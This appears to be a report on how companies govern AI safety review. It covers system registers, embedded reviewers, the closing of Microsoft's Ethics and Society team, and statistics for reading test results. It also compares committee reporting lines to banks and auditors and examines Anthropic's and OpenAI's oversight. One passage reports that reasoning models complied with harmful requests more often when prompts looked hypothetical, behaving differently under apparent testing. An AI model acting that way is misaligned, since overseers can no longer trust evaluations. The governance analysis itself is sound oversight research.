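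A register is most useful when the committee has a new question about old systems, because a company with no list of its systems and their owners would not know whom to ask. To prepare for the EU AI Act's bans, which took effect in February 2025, Microsoft reviewed its systems already on the market. It sent screening questions to its engineering teams, and experts followed up on unclear answers, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

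*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes a related record called a bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software. A committee that learns of a flaw in one model can use these records to find every product built on it. The catalogue draws on 205 academic sources and 69 from industry and elsewhere. It collects practices that people recommend and use, but doesn't measure how well they work.

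Registers go out of date because no launch depends on correcting an old entry. A team may let its chatbot issue refunds while the register still lists it as only answering questions. Automatic records help. In 2025, Microsoft was connecting its review software to its model-training systems so that the details of each training run would be saved without manual entry.

A committee can also compare the register with a list kept for another purpose, such as the finance department's record of which teams pay for computing power or access to outside models. Suppose the committee picks 30 of those teams at random and finds that 6 run an AI system that isn't in the register. Its best estimate is that a fifth of all such teams run an unregistered system, though with so small a sample the true share could be between about 8% and 39%.

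### Reviewers inside teams

The register might list the customer-service model and its owner, but a reviewer who works with the team would also know that the engineer had tested the fix only in English. Microsoft started its champions programme in 2020 and has since added more senior roles in each division, up to a corporate vice-president who is responsible for the division's compliance.

IBM has a similar network, which the World Economic Forum describes in its case study of the company, *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021). Each business unit has "focal points", employees with training in AI ethics who look for problems in the unit's projects. They handle the lower-risk cases themselves and send the rest to IBM's AI Ethics Board. A wider network of volunteers promotes AI ethics among other staff. The focal points spare the board many easy cases, but the board doesn't see the ones they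 settle. It would have to re-examine some of them to check whether they were as low-risk as the focal points thought.

Champions and focal points review their own colleagues' work. Microsoft embeds its champions in the product groups, so a champion who sends a project for review may delay the plans of a manager who probably decides their promotion.

Interviews with about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development suggest that this pressure is real (Ali, Christin and colleagues, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023). The workers struggled to get attention for ethical problems in companies organised around product launches, and to show results in companies that reward what they can measure. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the colleagues who knew what was going on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, which was greater for people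 from marginalised backgrounds. A reorganisation can therefore unintentionally break a line between engineers and a committee when that line depends on two people who talk to each other.

Many companies have given the job to existing staff with other duties. *Management Structures and Functions* (Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews from 2017 to 2019 with managers responsible for data ethics, and on a 2019 survey. Most of the companies in the interviews had given the work to the privacy office, more by default than by design. One privacy manager said, "We've become the de facto ethics team." Legal departments were another common choice, partly because they already had people throughout the company who could spot problems. But more than half of the people in charge had a background in law or compliance, which is poor preparation for questioning an engineer's test results.

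Only 33% of the companies in the survey used a committee or similar body for formal review, and over 40% had an informal process or none. Hirsch and colleagues think their sample over-represented companies that took the subject seriously, so the true figures for 2019 were probably worse. These percentages and those of Rakova and colleagues are now old. Companies have since hired many more people for this work, but the pressure to launch has, if anything, increased.

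### The end of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Reviewers inside a team see more of its work, but they depend on its manager. A separate office is freer to object, but it often learns of a problem only after the design is finished, when changes are expensive. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which the company closed in March 2023, shows how hard it is for reviewers to be both close to the work and independent.

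The team worked inside Microsoft's AI organisation and helped designers apply the company's principles to products. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in the company. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* draws on a recording of the meeting that followed. John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he answered. He said the team would not disappear, because more of its work would move into the product teams. Five months later, the company laid off the remaining members.

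The team had worked closely enough with products to find real problems. In a 2022 memo, it warned about Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool. Testers who entered only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, got images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in its test countries without blocking those names, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes.

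Natasha Crampton, head of the Office of Responsible AI, gave a fuller reply a few weeks later. She wrote that Microsoft had moved former team members into user research and design teams and had invested in the team behind its service for OpenAI's models. Closing the rest of the team affected seven people. Nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI across the company, 129 of them full time. In her view, a single team could never have met the company's goals, and Microsoft was spreading specialists across the business as it did for privacy and security.

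She has a good argument for closeness. Seven people can't follow every product at a company the size of Microsoft, and designers may take advice more readily from a colleague than from a visitor. Her figures are much weaker evidence of independence. The other 220 or so people had other duties, and those in product teams presumably worked for managers who faced the same pressure to launch as Montgomery. The team's job had been to show product staff how to apply the office's principles, and a former employee told Platformer that staff didn't know how to do this from reading them.

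The Ethics and Society team was not very independent either, since the vice-president who closed it was also responsible for getting the new models out. Crampton's office reported to Smith, outside that chain of command, and it survived. One case can't show that the office survived because of its reporting line, especially since the closure came during a round of 10,000 layoffs. But it is a reason to look first at who can close a review team. The same question applies to OpenAI, which moved its safety teams under research.

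### Placing reviewers with a team but paying them elsewhere

Reviewers can work alongside a product team without being employed by it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They are on site every day, but the commission pays them and normally moves them to another plant after at most seven years. A safety committee's office could similarly hire reviewers, place each with a product team, and decide their pay and promotion. The product manager could comment on a reviewer's work but would not make those decisions.

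Reviewers who are paid separately can still defer to the people they review. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report found that the supervisors, many of whom worked on site at the large banks, deferred too much to the banks even though the Fed paid their salaries. One person he interviewed had seen this happen within three weeks on the job. Reviewers who share a team's lunches and deadlines may also come to share its view of what is normal, much as NASA's staff came to accept damaged seals.

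Regular rotation limits this, though reviewers lose some of their knowledge of the product with each move. Engineers may instead see a reviewer who works for someone else as an informer and become careful about what they say. That is a reason to make reviewers useful to the team, for example by having them help design tests, and to tell engineers from the start what a reviewer must report. On balance, the arrangement looks better than having reviewers answer to the product team's manager, but it costs more, and a company with three AI products may be able to afford only one such reviewer.

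### Access to test results and incident logs

With direct access, members or their staff can read what the engineers read, including the prompts that testers tried, the model's full answers, the scores, and reports of problems in use. The committee can start before the product is finished. Aether has organised what it calls Laser studies, in which experts from across Microsoft spend weeks or months examining a new technology. They studied GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and gave the product teams guidance months before either became generally available, according to Eric Horvitz's website.

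Incident reports arrive in larger numbers. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Staff filter the submissions using written definitions of what counts as a problem and how severe it is. In 2025 they classed 28% of reported cases as "not a vulnerability". Many of these were probably harmless, but a definition written for security flaws can exclude a safety problem that nobody foresaw. A committee that reads only the escalated cases would miss such problems, so it should also read a sample of the rejected ones.

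Random samples are good at finding common problems. If 1% of transcripts show a model doing something it shouldn't, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If only 1 in 10,000 do, the chance falls to 3%. For rare problems, the committee needs someone who can search the whole collection and knows what to search for.

Even a complete search of the logs can't find actions that weren't recorded. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving an entry in the central audit log. A separate logging system had recorded the activity. Microsoft analysed over 90 million security logs from that system and found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to harm customers. A committee with full access to the audit log alone would have seen nothing unusual. Committees should therefore ask which actions the company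 doesn't record and who last checked for such gaps.

Companies can fairly object to wide access because logs may contain customers' private messages or instructions for making a weapon. They can address this by giving read-only accounts to a few trained reviewers and removing names where possible. The committee, not the project team, should still choose which records the reviewers read.

### The skill to question a result

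Access is of little use to members who can't tell a good test from a bad one. If members learn that a model gave harmful answers in 1% of tests, down from 7%, they also need to know which version the engineers tested, whether its safety filters were on, who wrote the prompts, who judged the answers, and how many tests there were. Microsoft's engineers, for example, first tested the image generator MAI-Image-1 without filters, and it produced some harmful images. They then tested it again with filters on text and images. A good score with filters shows little about how the model would behave if a customer ran it without them.

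The number of tests matters most when the result looks perfect. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Microsoft's staff looked through more than 2,000 images from MAI-Image-2, the successor model, and found very few that were potentially harmful. Even if they had found none in 2,000, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.15%. On a service that makes a million images a day, that rate would mean about 1,500 harmful ones. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble what users type, which is often the weakest assumption.

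Engineers increasingly use one AI model to grade another, because people can't read all the answers. Suppose 20 of 10,000 answers are harmful. A grading model that catches 80% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 16 harmful answers and about 100 harmless ones, or about 116 in total. If a fix then halves the number of harmful answers to 10, the total falls only to about 108. A committee that sees only these totals might conclude that the fix hardly worked. To interpret them, members need to know how often people agree with the grading model, including on answers in other languages. Microsoft's researchers have found significant flaws in this method and in common ways of scoring red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

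Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Microsoft reports that reasoning models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt looked hypothetical or free of consequences. A test can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is in use. A committee member who knows this will ask whether the engineers compared test transcripts with transcripts from real use.

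Not everyone on the committee needs this expertise. Two members who have designed and run such tests could probably do most of the questioning, if they have staff who can rerun a test and a budget for outside specialists. The technical members should not come from the team under review. A lawyer or doctor on the committee may be the one who notices that a "minor" failure would break the law or injure a patient.

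If the committee reads only the project team's summary, these skills go to waste. Microsoft's public account of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send e-mails and schedule meetings, reports that tests "showed a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other risks. It doesn't give the number of attacks, the share that succeeded or the system used for comparison. Microsoft's own reviewers presumably saw far more, but a committee that received only that sentence would have no results to check and would have to rely on the team's opinion of its own product.

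## Whether the committee should report to the chief executive, the board or both

Suppose the safety committee gets all the test results for the customer-service model and concludes that the launch should wait a month. It will normally take this conclusion to the person or body it reports to, which usually also sets its budget and chooses its chair. The members therefore have some reason to think about how their conclusion will be received before they write it.

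A company has four main options. The table shows who holds three practical powers under each one, unless the company has written special rules.

| The committee reports to | Who can cut its budget | Who can edit its report before the directors read it | Who can remove its chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head of product or research | That head | That head, and then the chief executive | That head |
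| The chief executive | The chief executive | The chief executive | The chief executive |
| The board of directors | The board, usually working from figures that executives prepare | Nobody, if the committee writes to the directors itself | The board |
| Both the chief executive and the board | The board sets the total, and the chief executive manages the spending | Nobody, though the chief executive can add comments | The board, after hearing the chief executive |

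Reporting to the head of product or research is the weakest arrangement, because that person is usually responsible for the launch date. It keeps the committee close to the engineers, though, and the head can have a test rerun the same afternoon. This works well until the committee and the head disagree. The committee then has to bypass its superior, which Rodney Rocha felt unable to do at NASA even with a damaged shuttle in orbit. The head can also shut the committee down, as happened to Microsoft's Ethics and Society team.

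A chief executive can overrule the product head and move the launch date, so a committee that reports to the chief executive could help prevent a failure like the Challenger launch, in which the people at the top never heard the objection. But the committee can do little when the chief executive knows the facts and wants to go ahead, as OpenAI's executives did after the two employees' warning about monitoring. It then has no one else to appeal to, and it relies on the chief executive to tell the directors about the disagreement.

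A company can reduce the conflict by having the committee report to an executive who has no product to launch. Microsoft did roughly this when it put its Office of Responsible AI under its president. But the chief executive can still overrule that executive, so the committee becomes more independent of the product teams but not of the top of the company.

Only the board can protect the committee from every manager, including the chief executive. The main drawback of reporting to the board is delay. If the board meets six times a year, a finding waits about a month on average for the next meeting, and a launch may be two days away. The committee therefore needs the right to call a named director between meetings. It also still needs managers to cooperate, because directors can't tell an engineer to rerun a test. If managers see the committee as the board's inspector, they may stop inviting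 it to early design meetings, when changes are easy to make.

If the committee reports to both, the chief executive can act on its concerns immediately and the board can protect it. However, each may assume that the other is dealing with a problem. They may also disagree about what the committee should work on, and then whichever of them approves its expenses tends to win. The arrangement depends on a written division of powers, which internal auditors have had decades to work out.

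### How internal auditors report to two superiors

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, used to recommend a "dual-reporting relationship", in wording that *Standards Update Mapping new to old* reproduces. The IIA's current rules, the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect in January 2025 and keep the idea without using that phrase.

Internal auditors report in two ways, functionally and administratively. Functional reporting covers what the auditors may examine, what they conclude and whether their head keeps the job. Administrative reporting covers daily employment matters such as expenses, leave and office space. *IIA Global Internal Audit Standards update* (2024), from the accounting firm Plante Moran, explains that the head of internal audit should always report functionally to the board. If that person reports administratively to an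 executive, the board should also talk with them regularly without executives present.

Under the IIA standards, the board approves the charter that sets out the auditors' mandate, and it authorises the appointment and removal of their head. Senior managers can give their opinion on both. At least once a year, the head must confirm to the board that the auditors are still independent and report any interference. The board also discusses each year whether the auditors have enough money and staff. According to the IIA's *Two-way mapping* of the old and new rules, an audit department that can't meet a requirement has to record why and what it did instead. That record makes it harder for an exception to become permanent unnoticed.

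The audit model is weak on pay because the standards call for the board to give senior management its input on the audit head's performance and pay, which leaves management plenty of room to decide both. A company copying the model for a safety committee should probably have the board itself approve the chair's pay.

The division between functional and administrative matters also needs to change for AI. Auditors can do much of their work from documents, but a safety committee needs accounts on the test systems and computing power to rerun tests. An executive could treat these as ordinary administration and delay them, leaving the committee formally independent but unable to do its checks. The board should therefore settle access and computing power along with the mandate, and leave contracts, expenses and holidays to the executive.

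A more basic limit of the analogy is that auditors mostly review decisions after managers have made them, while a safety committee often helps decide whether to release a model. Auditors stay out of running the business so that they never check their own work, but a committee that has approved a release can't give the directors a neutral opinion on it. The committee is more like a bank's chief risk officer, who takes part in decisions about loans and trading and must be able to oppose them. In 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule requiring the chief risk officers of large US bank holding companies to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

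### Risk officers and losses at banks in the financial crisis

The rule followed a crisis in which banks with different reporting lines had fared differently. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid studied these differences, starting from a sample of 372 US banks. They measured the return on each bank's shares through the crisis of 2007 and 2008, and the bank's profit as a share of its shareholders' capital. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures, mostly by losing less, than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

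The usual signs of good governance did not predict smaller losses. Banks with more independent directors, for example, generally did no better and sometimes did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis, boards had pushed managers to take risks that looked good for shareholders. If so, an independent board can want growth as much as a chief executive, and a reporting line to the board helps only when the directors want to hear about risk.

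Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the strength of risk management more broadly in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), using an index for just over 70 large US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, ranked among its five best-paid people, and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee had experienced members and met often. Including pay was clever because any bank can hand out a title, but few pay a risk officer nearly as much as the chief executive unless the job matters.

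Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. During the crisis, banks that had a higher index beforehand had lower tail risk, a smaller proportion of bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets the next year.

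Neither study shows that moving a risk officer's reporting line would make a bank safer, because cautious banks may both avoid bad loans and choose to have their risk officer report to the board. Suppose reporting lines don't affect losses, and that in a crisis 40 cautious banks lose 20% each while 60 other banks lose 40% each. If the risk officer reports to the board at 30 of the cautious banks and 15 of the others, those 45 banks still lose less on average, about 27% compared with about 36% for the remaining 55.

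Ellul and Yerramilli deal with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any trait that never changes, such as a long tradition of caution. It doesn't remove the effect of traits that change, since a new chief executive who is nervous about mortgages might promote the risk officer and sell the mortgages in the same year. The index also combines pay, rank and committee experience, so a company can't use it to decide which of them to copy. And both studies rely heavily on a single crisis, in which many banks lost money on the same kinds of loans.

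Share prices are also an awkward measure of AI safety. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, but much of the harm from an AI system can fall on people who own no shares in the company that built it. Still, the bank studies are useful evidence against the worry that a risk officer who answers to the board will be ignored as an outsider. Banks whose risk officers had a line to the board or high standing among the executives did better in these samples.

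### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) gives the best argument against making a committee answer to a demanding board. In their model, directors both advise the chief executive and monitor him. To give good advice they need to know what he knows, but the same knowledge helps them see when to overrule him. A chief executive who values control therefore has to weigh better advice against a greater risk of being overruled.

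In a simplified version of the model, the chief executive shares what he knows if *A* > *p* × *C*, where *A* is the value of the board's advice to him, *p* is how much sharing raises the chance that the board will overrule him, and *C* is how much he loses if it does. Suppose *A* is 10 and *C* is 50. With a friendly board, sharing raises the chance by 10 percentage points, so his expected loss is 5 and he shares. With a strict board, sharing raises it by 40 points, so his expected loss is 20 and he keeps quiet. The strict board then knows too little to advise or monitor him well. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management sometimes serves shareholders better.

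The same calculation applies lower down in a company. An engineer with a vague worry can get useful advice from a safety committee, but if everyone knows the committee tells the directors everything it hears, the engineer's manager may want the team to talk to a lawyer first. A committee that depends on voluntary questions, such as those sent to Microsoft's Ask-AETHER line, could therefore receive fewer of them if it reports to the board.

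Empirical evidence for the idea is mixed. *The costs of intense board monitoring* (Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash, 2011) found that companies whose independent directors did a great deal of monitoring supervised their executives better but made worse acquisitions and innovated less. This fits the model, but it would also happen if busy directors had less time to give advice. *Do independent directors cause improvements in firm transparency?* (Christopher Armstrong, John Core and Wayne Guay, 2014) used a more convincing method. It studied companies that new US rules had forced to add independent directors, and found that the gap between what insiders and outside investors knew became smaller. This is evidence against the model, although the study measured public information and not what chief executives told directors in private.

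Another assumption of the model is that the board learns the important facts from the chief executive. A direct line weakens that assumption, because test results reach the committee whether or not he chooses to share them. The line is therefore most valuable to a strict board, which would otherwise hear the least from him. He can still withhold information the committee doesn't know to ask for, such as a promise to a large customer or a plan for next year's models.

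Adams and Ferreira also consider systems with two boards, like Germany's, which can separate advising from monitoring. A safety committee can do something similar on a small scale. It could treat early design questions as requests for advice, which stay with the team, and use written triggers to determine which findings go to the directors. The engineer with the vague worry could then ask freely, and the product manager would know in advance that a leak of customers' details always goes to the directors.

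### Legal rules on access to the board

Several bodies of law deal with the same problem for other jobs. The table lists the main ones and how far each one applies to AI companies.

| Rule | What it asks for | Force over AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 38 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The data protection officer reports directly to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. The company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it | Binding on companies that must have such an officer, but only for personal data |
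| US Sentencing Guidelines, section 8B2.1 | Whoever runs the compliance programme day to day has adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or a group of its members | No duty to comply, but a company convicted of a federal crime can get a lower fine |
| Delaware court rulings on oversight | Directors try in good faith to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to them, and respond to warning signs | Binding on directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, including Anthropic |
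| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | Companies assign responsibility for severe risks at each level, from the board to the technical teams | Voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act |

The GDPR has the strongest protection for an individual, and a company could copy its wording almost directly into a safety committee's charter. But Article 38 has the data protection officer report to "the highest management level", which can mean the chief executive's team, so it doesn't settle the choice between executives and directors. A company must appoint an officer if, for example, its core business involves monitoring people regularly and on a large scale. An AI developer that meets this condition has to protect an officer who objects to how it handles chat records, but Article 38 doesn't protect a colleague who objects that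 a model can help make a weapon.

Under the Sentencing Guidelines, a compliance head's direct access to the board can reduce a company's fine. An organisation starts with a culpability score of 5, and an effective compliance programme takes off 3 points. With no other adjustments, this lowers the fine from 1 to 2 times the base amount to 0.4 to 0.8 times. The company usually loses this credit if a senior executive took part in the crime. It can keep the credit if it meets several conditions, including that the compliance head has express authority to speak personally to the board, promptly about suspected crimes and at least once a year about the programme. Direct access therefore matters most under the Guidelines when executives took part in the crime. However, the Guidelines apply only to crimes, and a company can release a dangerous model without committing one.

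Delaware's rulings come from cases in which people died. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on safety reports. Managers had received warnings, but the board's minutes did not show that the directors had heard about them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue and called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream.

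The state's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's directors had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and heard about the subject only when managers chose to raise it. Both cases settled, Boeing's for $237.5 million, so neither court held a trial on whether the directors were liable. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is hard when a board has made any real effort. In a 2023 ruling on McDonald's, the Court of Chancery added that senior officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs upward.

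If a company sells little besides AI models, a court could well regard the models' safety as mission critical. Under the rulings, the directors would then be expected to have some regular source of safety information that doesn't depend on managers' discretion. The rulings wouldn't require the board to give a safety committee its own reporting line, and they don't apply to companies incorporated elsewhere, such as Microsoft, a Washington state corporation.

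Of these rules, the EU code most directly addresses who should report to whom. It presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if a board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees severe risks. The head of research or product can own and manage those risks, but an executive who is not responsible for research or product development has to support and monitor that work. Someone such as the head of internal audit then gives the overseeing body assurance that the process works. A company whose only safety reviewers report to the head of product would not fit this description. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

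### Anthropic's approval by its board and its trust

Anthropic sends some risk decisions to two bodies above its executives. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

Every three to six months, the company's experts write a Risk Report assessing its models and the measures meant to keep them safe, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and their criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and decide on any resulting plans for development or release. After deciding, they normally share their decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects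 most of the directors.

The exception concerns marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The argument became more important in February 2026, when the company rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that one developer might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewrite also dropped an implied promise to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. They were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. An executive under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that a rival would do the same anyway, so it is sensible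 to require someone else's agreement here.

The approval rule only partly fills the gap Kevin Frazier pointed out, because it covers a periodic report on many models and not a particular release. Anthropic can release a new model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company must publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't require the board or the trust to approve the analysis.

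The trigger is also vague. The policy doesn't define a "major role" and leaves the Responsible Scaling Officer to interpret its terms, so one of the two decision-makers can judge whether they need anyone else's approval. Williams and Freund suggested a simpler rule that would require the board to approve the release of any model above a set level of capability. Anthropic has found that capability is hard to measure too, but outsiders can at least check a test score. Version 3.4 doesn't include such a rule.

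The trustees have some means of checking the executives' judgement. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026, version history). An outside reviewer who reads the full reasoning could point out that it relies on marginal risk more than the executives had thought. But the trust will request that review only if something in its briefings or the report looks doubtful.

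The policy does better on who can edit the report. At least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions, so if executives soften a finding, the people who wrote it may notice. The internal criticism is also sent with the report, which is much like attaching the engineer's main doubt to the slide about the customer-service model. However, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still send both.

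The policy lists the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties, which include overseeing whether the work has enough resources. But its governance rules don't say who appoints the officer or whose consent the company needs to dismiss them, even though staff complaints about the officer must go to at least one director. This is a serious gap by the auditors' standard. An officer's refusal to sign a report is useful only if the chief executive can't replace the officer with someone who will sign it.

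The two approving bodies are not equally independent. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, and the president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the trust's seats on the board was vacant shortly before that filing, which left six directors. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have decided an evenly split vote on his own company's risk report.

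The trust's separate approval matters for this reason. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that its arrangements are meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. In October the trust had four trustees and an empty seat, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They can say no to a chief executive, but they would probably need their own technical staff to know when they should. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly describes the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

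New shareholders have little say over this. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading in November. Public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the ordinary votes. A company owned by the seven founders holds the other 50.1% through a single share, which lapses if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of shares, vote with them. A trust that blocked a report could therefore face pressure from the people whose work it had blocked, though they would have to act together and openly.

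The executives can also get around the trust more easily by changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the trust. The trustees can refuse to approve a report that relies on marginal risk, but the board only has to consult them before repealing the rule that lets them refuse. If the board repealed it over their objections, their remaining remedy would be to replace the directors they had elected.

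## What OpenAI's board and safety committee were told, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's boardroom than about any other AI company's because several OpenAI directors and executives had to testify under oath in a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying its charitable purpose. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Some of the testimony was about what the directors knew about new models and who had told them.

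### The board that learned of ChatGPT from Twitter

In 2022, a single nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI. It could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its duty was to the charity's mission, not to investors. Yet when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Helen Toner, one of the directors, learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She had come to believe that Altman didn't want to help the directors oversee the company.

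The executives knew about the ChatGPT launch and decided whether to tell the board. They may have thought in good faith that it was too minor to mention, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and developers could already use closely related models. A rule requiring executives to tell directors about every public release in advance would have left them no such choice.

Natasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, said in a video deposition that OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors, but that it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them.

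### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft used GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Campbell didn't think the model posed a great risk. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she wanted the company to set strong precedents while the technology was still fairly weak.

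Executives didn't tell the nonprofit's directors about the test in India. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped a director in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked whether they knew about it. Altman had not mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The directors learned about the India test by chance, but any director can ask for proof of approval, as Toner did.

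Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared another model to skip the safety board's review. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Hagey's book identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reports that Murati had checked with the company's top lawyer, who had said no such thing.

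In this case the chief executive, Sam Altman, controlled a message between the lawyers and the Deployment Safety Board. A company can prevent this by accepting an exemption only from the person entitled to grant it. If the lawyers had needed to write to the safety board themselves, nobody would have had to rely on Altman's account of what they had said.

### OpenAI's answer

In *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Altman told the jury he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. He also rejected Musk's central claim that he and others had tried to steal a charity. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that he argued OpenAI could raise enough money only by shifting to a for-profit structure. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict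 sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati or the directors.

Several of the witnesses had reasons to be critical of Altman. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss him in November 2023, and Murati now runs another AI company. Campbell conceded to OpenAI's lawyers that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify as an expert. He thought no board should tolerate a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled others about it. But he was assuming that Musk's lawyers had the facts right, so his opinion is not evidence that Altman did this.

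OpenAI can also cite a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The firm found that his conduct did not require his removal. These findings support Altman more than they support the old arrangement, because a board that gets most of its facts from the chief executive can't oversee safety once it stops trusting him.

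Dismissing Altman didn't solve the directors' problem. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Toner and McCauley then left the board. Directors who doubt what a chief executive tells them need a smaller step than firing him, such as a standing right to question his staff.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its nine original members were Altman, three other directors and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment. The committee could learn about a problem quickly because the people running the technical work were members. But it was poorly positioned to overrule Altman, because he and his subordinates made up two-thirds of it. By April 2025, only two of the five employees still held the same or similar jobs, according to the newsletter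 Obsolete.

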